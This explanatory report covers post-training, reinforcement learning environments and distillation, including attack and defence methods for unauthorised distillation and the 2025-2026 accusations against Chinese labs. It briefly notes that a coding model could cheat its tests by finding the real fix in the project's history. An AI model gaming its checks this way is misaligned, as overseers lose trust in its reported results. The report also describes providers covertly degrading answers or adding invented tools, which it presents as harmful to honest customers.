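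Olmo 3 trained on about 105,000 questions. One program compared mathematical answers with the known result, another ran code against tests, and others checked whether an answer had followed instructions about its form. A Qwen3 model graded ordinary conversation. The scores of the larger Olmo 3 model show what each stage contributed:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | After three times as many steps |
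|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The long reinforcement learning run greatly improved mathematics and instruction-following. It also erased the gain in conversation from preference training and left the model slightly worse at recalling facts. The team stopped for lack of computing power, although the scores were still rising.

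### Practice with tools

A product that repairs software has to open files, run commands and react to what happens, so developers train it in simulated workplaces called environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a model family from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says a good environment needs a meaningful task and a reliable way to check the result.

Z.ai builds its programming environments from real projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It looks for reported problems and the changes that fixed them. Software then installs each project in a sealed virtual computer and runs its tests with and without each fix. Tests that fail without the fix and pass with it can show whether the model has solved the problem, while tests that pass both times can show whether it has broken anything else. Z.ai has built more than 10,000 such environments from thousands of projects in nine programming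 languages.

In Nvidia's version, the model may take up to 200 turns, and hidden tests then give it a score of 1 or 0. A model could cheat by finding the real fix in the project's stored history, so Nvidia deletes everything recorded after the bug report and blocks downloads from GitHub.

Other environments cover office work. Nvidia built one in which the model answers an analyst's questions by searching company filings. For web research, Z.ai collected more than two million pages, linked the people, places and things they mention, and generated questions that require following several links. It threw out any question that a model without tools answered correctly even once in eight tries.

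Attempts at such tasks are slow. For one programming and search model, Nvidia collected 1,024 attempts before each update and let each run for up to two hours. Its earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) put software tasks in a separate stage so that they would not hold up quicker ones. Z.ai uses one group of chips to generate attempts continuously while another trains the model and sends the new weights to the first group every few updates. It throws away attempts that failed only because the virtual computer crashed.

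A model can also become too dependent on one set of tools. Nvidia tested a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 71% of them with the software Nvidia normally uses to run its tests, but only 48% inside OpenAI's Codex. Adding 65 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning, mostly on bug reports, code and records of changes, raised the Codex figure to 62%.

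### What the closed labs pay for

Closed labs do not publish what they spend on environments and expert-written examples, so the available figures come from suppliers, investors and the press. A model may need a working copy of a website to practise on, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that labs outsource much of the slow, routine programming needed to build these copies. Scale AI, long one of the largest data contractors, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta has since absorbed most of the company.

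*Feeding the machine* reports that there are no good statistics on the labs' spending on training data, but that investors and industry insiders put it at more than $10 billion a year, nearly all of it by about five companies. According to *Silicon Valley Drives $1B Surge in AI Training Environments*, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments alone. That would be about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on research computing in 2025.

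Some of this money goes to highly qualified people. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes a supplier whose writers include doctors, lawyers, investment bankers and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Surge also sells ready-made datasets. If two labs buy the same one, their models may share habits even if neither lab copied the other.

### Why the attempts must be the model's own

Generating attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 20 eight-chip machines generated attempts and another 8 did the training. The training machines were idle about three quarters of the time. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and a typical update took 1,000 seconds, including 125 seconds of training. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computing as training for the larger model and 14 times as much for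 the smaller one. The extended run used 224 chips for 21 days, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It took about 12% as many chip-hours as the main pre-training run.

GRPO could do little with answers bought from a stronger model, though buying them would seem to avoid this expense. If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero. The group would also lack the student's own mistakes, so training could not make them less common.

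There is also a statistical obstacle. The policy-gradient formula averages over attempts that the current model writes. To use another model's attempts, the software would have to multiply each one by

$$\frac{p_{\text{student}}(o \mid q)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(o \mid q)}$$

to correct for how much more or less often the student would have written it. Suppose the student gives each token 99.9% of the probability that the teacher gave it. Over 10,000 tokens the factor shrinks to $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00005. If the student gives each token 95%, the factor is about $10^{-223}$, and the attempt counts for nothing. A customer of a closed model usually cannot calculate the factor at all, because the service does not reveal the teacher's probabilities.

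A model's own attempts go out of date as training changes the model, so Z.ai records which version wrote each attempt and discards attempts from versions that are too old. It also ignores individual tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

A developer can fine-tune a model on another model's answers. To train a reasoning specialist, Nvidia fine-tuned a partly trained Ultra on 40 billion tokens, most of them written by DeepSeek-V4 models, and then applied reinforcement learning using the specialist's own attempts. The specialist scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of olympiad mathematics (92.5 to 88.0) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (32.1 to 34.5).

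A company that distils a rival's model can therefore shorten its fine-tuning, but it still needs the chips and environments for reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that distillation is harder now that the best models depend on reinforcement learning at scale. He adds that the Chinese labs' published research shows they do reinforcement learning very well despite their shortage of chips.

### Distillation inside one company

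A company that owns both models can have the teacher correct the student's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \ln p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a token a 10% probability and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is 1.39 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is $-2.30$ and the token becomes less likely. The student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end, and needs no tests or other attempts to compare against. Z.ai uses one attempt per question at this stage instead of 32. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a developer can get from its own models or from open-weight ones.

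Developers use distillation to make smaller models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model designed to run on a user's own device and distilled from a larger model, Muse Spark. Ettinger and colleagues believe that Alibaba's small Qwen3 models know more facts than Olmo 3's smaller model mainly because Alibaba distilled them from its largest one.

On-policy distillation can also combine specialists. Nvidia trained more than ten versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, each for one kind of work, and then had them teach a single student. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two, one trained for tasks with tools and one for good conduct. Nvidia's results varied a good deal by subject:

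| Test | Student after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After learning from the specialists | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

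The student closed only 17% of the gap on the academic questions. Nvidia says the student seldom tried the lines of reasoning the teacher had learned from DeepSeek's answers, so the teacher had few useful attempts to correct. On office work, Nvidia first had to fine-tune the student briefly on data like the teacher's. Without that step, the student scored 35.3 instead of 46.7.

The student outperformed its teacher on the command-line tasks. It did best on data-science problems, and Nvidia thinks it picked up useful skills from the office specialist. A student can also outperform a single teacher if the company selects the teacher's best work. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and the company collects 16 attempts. The chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%. A student trained only on the correct attempts sees a solution to nearly every such problem,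 though the teacher fails on most attempts.

Lambert believes something like this happened at Anthropic, whose cheaper model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time better than its larger one, Claude Opus (in the 3.5 generation, as he recalls). He attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from internal versions of Opus, and to fast development with high-quality data. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's training recipe, but it has said that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

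Lambert also says the labs keep some models solely to generate training data. Rivals can't query those models and can only collect answers from the products trained on them.

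## How one model is trained on another's answers

A rival can collect only text from the products that closed labs sell, but the original form of distillation used much more. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to give a small model the abilities of a large one that was too expensive to offer to the public. They worked at Google and had both models, so the small one could learn from everything the large one computed.

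### Learning from probabilities

A trained model gives some probability to every wrong answer as well as to the right one. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a model may see only a tiny chance that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance that it shows a carrot. A student that sees these probabilities learns how the teacher generalises. Very small probabilities hardly affect training, however, so the researchers first evened them out using a number $T$, the temperature:

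$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score the model gives to answer $i$. At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary calculation that turns scores into probabilities, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together.

Suppose a language model knows only three tokens and has to continue the text "She poured the milk into a":

| Token | Teacher's score | Probability at $T=1$ | At $T=2$ | At $T=4$ |
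|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| cup | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| shoe | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The student trains on a loss with two parts:

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;-\; \alpha \ln s$$

In the first part, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the higher temperature. In the second, $s$ is the student's ordinary probability for the correct token. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small $\alpha$, so that the student learned mostly from the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the corrections from the first part by about that much.

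Suppose the student's scores are 4 for "glass" and 2 each for "cup" and "shoe", and the correct token is "glass". Ordinary training lowers "cup" and "shoe" by the same amount, since both are wrong. Training on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2 raises "cup" and lowers "shoe", so the student learns from one example that a cup is a more reasonable place to put milk than a shoe.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors and a smaller one (the student) trained in the normal way made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each digit, it made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one number that had made the student too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from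 the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### What a closed model gives away

A customer of a closed model could not repeat that experiment. Many providers once returned the probabilities of some tokens but have since restricted them (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation in the original sense is therefore impossible through an API. He prefers the term "synthetic data" for today's practice of training on a stronger model's answers.

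In the milk example, the customer would receive only the word "glass". If the customer asked repeatedly, the answer would be "cup" about one time in eight and "shoe" about one time in 460. A real answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model chooses each from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

The distiller trains on the collected text with the same loss as in any supervised fine-tuning. Over a very large number of samples, the training target is the same as in Hinton's method at a temperature of 1, because a token that the teacher writes 12% of the time appears in 12% of the samples. But each answer contains only one token at each point, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same probabilities.

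Neither the teacher's weights nor its architecture passes to the student. What does pass depends on what the distiller asks the teacher to do.

### Requests and answers

The simplest method is to collect requests paired with answers. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) describes two early examples, both built on Meta's LLaMA models. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 52,000 pairs written by GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers used 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, and estimated that their model reached "90% of ChatGPT quality".

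A student can learn a great deal about format from 52,000 answers. It learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, how long an answer should be, when to use a list and what tone to take. It can't learn much of what the teacher knows about the world, because the answers cover only a tiny fraction of that knowledge. If the teacher confidently states a fact that was not in the student's pre-training data, the student may learn to sound confident when it is guessing.

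When the teacher uses tools, the collected text also shows its actions in order. A coding model might search for an error message, open two files, make a small change and run the tests. The student can learn both the exact form of the commands and the habit of testing a change before declaring it finished. Lambert thought this made Claude an unusually valuable teacher in early 2026, because no other model handled long tasks with tools quite as well. He expected the advantage to fade within months as other models caught up. The habits may also be tied to particular software, as Nvidia found when it tested its own model inside OpenAI's Codex.

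### Reasoning traces

A teacher model's answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while its reasoning trace shows how it divided up the problem, which approach failed and how it checked the result. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. The ones built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

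*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares these students with Qwen2.5 models that learned from only 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Weights in the student | MATH, 1,000 examples | MATH, 800,000 examples | AIME, 1,000 examples | AIME, 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 42.6 | 81.8 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
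| 7 billion | 74.0 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| 14 billion | 79.4 | 90.4 | 23.3 | 58.6 |
| 32 billion | 87.0 | 91.4 | 36.7 | 83.3 |

On MATH, the easier test, a large student did almost as well with 1,000 examples as with 800,000. Small students needed the larger set on MATH, and every student needed it on AIME, a hard competition for American school pupils. AIME has so few problems that each is worth about three points, which explains how the smallest student could beat one nearly five times its size. DeepSeek also built its two smallest students on Qwen models that already specialised in mathematics, so the number of examples was not the only difference between students.

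Results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, suggest that students learn method from traces more readily than knowledge. The largest student scored 60.1 after training on 1,000 examples and 59.6 after training on 800,000. Smaller students did gain from the larger set, so the evidence is weak.

Distillation also worked better than having a small model learn to reason by itself. DeepSeek trained two 32-billion-weight Qwen models, one by reinforcement learning alone and the other on R1's output. The first scored 47.0 on the 2024 AIME and the second scored 72.6. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

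### Grades and tasks

The student can also write the answers itself and have the teacher grade them. The distiller sends the teacher an attempt with a list of criteria, and uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. This overcomes the obstacle described in the previous section, because the student produces the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some requests it traced to DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. Lambert thinks the grades are extremely unlikely to have fed directly into a training run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts. A developer could also save the grades to train its own reward model.

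A score from 1 to 10 contains at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information, far less than a trace of several thousand words. The student learns the teacher's standards but must find out how to meet them by trial and error. It can also pick up the teacher's biases. If the teacher gives longer answers higher scores, the student will learn to write longer answers.

The teacher can also write the tasks. Anthropic says distillers have tried to generate tens of thousands of different problems for reinforcement learning. Good tasks give the student a range of topics and a level of difficulty, but no solutions, so the distiller still needs a reliable way to check the student's work.

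Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign, because developers mainly use the stronger model to refine data they already have.

### Strong teachers with weak students

The best model available is often not the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They then trained five different base models on each teacher's solutions, repeated the whole process three times and averaged the results. The table gives some of the scores on four mathematics tests combined:

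| Teacher | Teacher's weights | Teacher's own score | Qwen student, 14 billion weights | LLaMA student, 8 billion | Qwen student, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 120 billion | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | 14 billion | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
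| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |

A teacher with 4 billion weights trained students about as well as one with 671 billion, and trained the smallest student better. OpenAI's model solved more problems than QwQ but was a much worse teacher. Yang and colleagues suspect that student models have difficulty learning unfamiliar ways of reasoning. If so, a Chinese developer that distils an American model may benefit less because its own model reasons in a different style.

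Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which solutions would help a student. For each token in a solution, they took the probability $p$ that the untrained student gave it and its rank $r$ among all the tokens the student might have written. They then computed

$$\frac{\sum r}{\sum (-\ln p)}$$

over the whole solution. Lower values are better. A single token that the student gave a 90% probability and ranked first has a ratio of 9.5, and teaches it almost nothing. A token with a probability of 1% and a rank of 50 has a ratio of 10.9, and is too strange to the student to be much use. A token with a probability of 10% that ranks second has a ratio of only 0.87. The student would probably not have written it but had it in mind. Across all five students, this measure tracked the later test scores closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

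Other experiments have found a similar mismatch. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to write short solutions. The student scored 58.96 with the ordinary teacher and 56.88 with the concise one, probably because the short solutions left out steps it needed. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small students learned better from short solutions and got much worse after training on even a little long text. Evidently, length alone doesn't determine which solutions suit a student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this more directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and checking whether it can finish the rest. The paper describes the choice of teacher as an open problem.

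Training on the wrong teacher's answers can waste money and even make a model worse. The Olmo team's model got worse after further training on Qwen3's reasoning traces, and Lambert says researchers have seen many such cases. A developer with millions of collected answers therefore still has to run experiments to find out which ones to use, and pay for the computing.

### Why labs hide the reasoning

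The Frontier Model Forum considers collecting reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and showed customers a model-written summary instead. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. According to Libon and colleagues, Anthropic began summarising Claude's reasoning starting with Claude 4, and summaries also reduce the time users wait.

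Hiding the traces makes it harder for honest customers to check how a model reached its answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that a summary can introduce errors and leave out key steps, which makes users trust the model less.

Two papers from 2026, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* and *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, found that hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection. Providers have since changed their systems, and Anthropic says it now looks for requests designed to draw out Claude's reasoning.

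### Spoiling the answers

Because customers must receive some text, researchers have tried to alter it in ways that keep it useful to readers but make it bad training data. Jiang tested nine such defences, using a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights as the teacher and an older Qwen model with 7 billion as the student. The teacher answered 10,000 requests, Jiang applied each defence to the saved answers, and the student trained on the result. The first three columns of scores show how the student performed after training. The last shows how useful the teacher's altered answers were to an honest customer with a mathematics problem.

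| Defence | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's mathematics, as customers receive it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of requests | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

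Paraphrasing the answers did not help, and wrong answers harmed customers more than the student model. Removing the working was the only defence with a large effect. It left the student worse at mathematics than before distillation but did not harm its programming. Jiang suggests that a student can learn from finished code because a program already contains its own reasoning. He concludes that such defences are generally insufficient, because an answer that is useful to a customer is usually just as useful to a distiller.

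The experiment probably overstates both the benefits and the drawbacks of removing the working. The defence was supposed to delete the steps from a finished response and keep the final answer, which should not have affected the teacher's accuracy. Instead, the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which suggests that the defence often deleted or damaged the answer too, so the student may have trained on faulty data. A commercial model that reasons in private and then writes a complete answer would not lose accuracy in this way.

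The other results may make the defences look weaker than they are. Jiang compared each student with one that had trained on unaltered answers, not with the student before any training. The student could already program well, so its programming scores may have stayed high because it had little to learn from the teacher. He also tested only one pair of models, both from the same family.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) got much stronger results by having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. They instructed it to keep the answer and the meaning but make the text worse for training. An automatic search then improved the instructions by testing them on stand-in students. The best version cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left them below 20% on two mathematics tests. The effect was larger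 for more capable students, apparently because they learned the damaged reasoning better. The same method can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that may later help prove where a student's training data came from.

The teacher became more accurate, by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other, because the second model corrected the teacher's mistakes while rewriting its traces. But the teacher had 7 billion weights and the second model had 120 billion. A frontier lab has no model that much stronger than its best product, so it is unlikely to get the same improvement, and it would have to pay to run two models for every trace. The students were also small, with 1 to 3 billion weights.

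Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, do without a second model by adjusting the teacher's internal state as it writes, which changes its style. They apply this only to suspicious requests and can switch styles between requests, so a distiller has trouble spotting a constant pattern. They report that students consistently learned less, while the teacher's answers mostly stayed correct and took little longer to produce. The defence works only if the provider can tell which requests are suspicious.

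In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, revealing some of the defences it had deployed. According to Libon and colleagues, the code showed that Anthropic's servers could add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions without telling the user. A student model trained on these exchanges would presumably learn to call tools that do not exist. The code also summarised Claude's reasoning between its uses of real tools.

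### What counts as breaking a defence

Most of these tests assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the answers without checking them. A real distiller would look at the data first. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a defence without stating how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the service it can use.

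Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence from 2025, against a slightly more careful distiller. When the teacher chooses its next token, this method favours tokens that are likely to make a student worse. In the original tests it lowered students' accuracy by about 40%, while the teacher lost about 20%. Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 arithmetic problems, and found that simple cleaning of the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the distiller made twice as many requests as there were questions, the student recovered almost completely from the milder settings of the defence. When the distiller could also use one extra feature that some services offer and others have withdrawn, the student recovered almost completely at every setting they considered practical.

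The argument for allowing the extra requests is that honest customers would need them too. If a defence reduces the teacher's accuracy to 70%, a customer who needs a correct answer has to ask at least $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, times on average. A distiller can reasonably expect the same allowance, so a defence that spoils more answers justifies more requests.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Its distiller gives more weight in training to the collected answers that seem most valuable, and several defences that had looked strong were much less effective against it.

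Trace rewriting has held up better so far. Libon and colleagues list it among the defences that researchers had tested only against a simple attacker. Ma and colleagues tested it against two more careful attackers, one that paraphrased the rewritten traces and one that concentrated on their most informative steps, and both ended up with worse students. But two failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence can be trusted. A distiller who saw its student getting worse could also discard the traces and look for a better teacher.

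Libon and colleagues worry most about false confidence. A company or government that relies on a defence tested only against a weak attacker may stop looking for a better one.

### Checking accounts and degrading answers

Providers can instead try to keep distillers out. Anthropic says it uses automatic classifiers to recognise distillation, looks for groups of accounts that act together, and shares what it finds with other labs and cloud companies. It has also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had used most often to gain access. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, usually looks innocent, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

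Anthropic has not said how much distillation these checks prevent. It concedes that the services that resell access to Claude run large networks of fake accounts and replace each account it bans. They also mix distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

The joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA published in September 2026 recommends that providers change the answers they give to accounts they suspect of distillation but have not banned. As SecureWorld describes it, a provider would give such an account shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another route, but they want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

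The evidence that this would work is mixed. Jiang's paraphrased answers, which were also correct but in a different style, did not harm the student model, while the more deliberate alterations by Ma and colleagues and by Ngo and Chattopadhyay did. Shallower reasoning would probably do more damage, but it would also harm anyone else who received it.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. These customers could easily outnumber the distillers caught, because few customers are distillers. In an invented example, 100 of a provider's 100,000 business customers are distillers, and its detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten degraded accounts would belong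 to honest customers. If it wrongly flagged only one honest customer in 10,000, about 10 honest customers would get degraded answers. No provider has published its real error rate.

Honest heavy users are the most likely to be caught, because a company that runs a large test or processes a million documents also sends many similar requests. SecureWorld notes that, now that the advice is public, such customers may wonder whether their answers have been degraded. A customer who noticed a decline would struggle to find the cause, because models' answers vary anyway and providers often update their systems.

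Lambert points out that a lab could withdraw its best models from the API and offer them only in its own products. He doubts any leading lab will, because API access is too basic a part of the business. Users would still see the models' answers in those products, and the advisory says one of the six companies it accuses targeted Claude Code.

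## The distillation campaigns reported since 2025

The public accusations began soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app on the iPhone, and OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

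Anthropic, Google and the US government have since made accusations of their own. Anthropic measures a campaign's size in exchanges (one request and its answer), while Google and OpenAI have given their figures in requests.

| Date and accuser | Accused | Alleged size | Alleged target | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure | OpenAI's models in general | A statement that OpenAI had banned accounts |
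| 12 February 2026, OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure | Answers and reasoning | A description of methods |
| 12 February 2026, Google | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign | Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English | A description of the requests |
| 23 February 2026, Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges, from about 24,000 accounts | Reasoning, tool use, coding | The kinds of data used to identify each company, and a sample request |
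| 23 April 2026, White House | Unnamed entities, mostly in China | "Tens of thousands" of accounts | American models in general | None |
| Mid-2026, Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges | Claude | A count |
| July 2026, White House | Moonshot | No figure | Claude Fable | None |
| 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Lists of models and methods |
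| September 2026, Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | About 190 million exchanges | Claude's hidden reasoning, coding, tool use | Counts, account numbers, descriptions of each operation |
| 30 September 2026, OpenAI | People working for Moonshot | 16,000 requests from 4,000 users in two days | Hidden reasoning | A timeline, but nothing on how OpenAI identified Moonshot |

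### The first counts

In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed those methods, Just Security reports. According to a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, Chinese developers now generate data, clean it and train on it in several stages. OpenAI can see requests arriving at its servers, but the later stages take place on other people's machines, so its knowledge of them must come from inference, published research or sources it has not named.

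Google's complaint the same day is harder to assess because Google named no culprit. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge and called the practice intellectual property theft.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first breakdown by company and explained in general terms how it had identified each company. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and the metadata (details such as where a request came from and when) led Anthropic to particular researchers. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the traffic with the company's published product plans, and it watched the campaign as it happened, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released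 a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Shared payments and coordinated timing show that one operator ran the accounts, but that operator could be a reseller with hundreds of unrelated customers. Links to named employees are much better evidence of a lab's involvement. They could still reflect engineers using Claude for ordinary work, though the repetition of the requests makes that less likely. One group of requests attributed to DeepSeek asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

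Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It published totals, descriptions and one request that only approximates the real ones. Nobody outside the company can check the totals without seeing the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells a competing product and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

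### The American government's accusations

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, also accused entities mostly based in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" in a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He promised to share intelligence with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. His figure resembles the one Anthropic published two months earlier, and he may have relied on it.

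Within weeks, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, quotes a letter that called the campaign "brazen" because it came so soon after the White House had promised to act.

In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, while defending open-weight models in general. Kratsios distinguished distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models, which he called vital to open innovation, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Under that test, whether distillation is acceptable depends on how the developer got the original model's answers.

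The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, on 8 September 2026. It lists the American models that each of six companies allegedly distilled, including 12 for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot.

The lists contain mistakes. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of the 12 (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out only in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 later that year, so the agencies may have meant the whole family and got the dates wrong. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use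 it.

The accusation could still be true despite these mistakes, but they make it unclear where the lists came from. AI developers routinely run rivals' models on the same tests as their own, and records of those tests would include many models that nobody trained on. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, which would have been a strange choice of teacher model in 2025.

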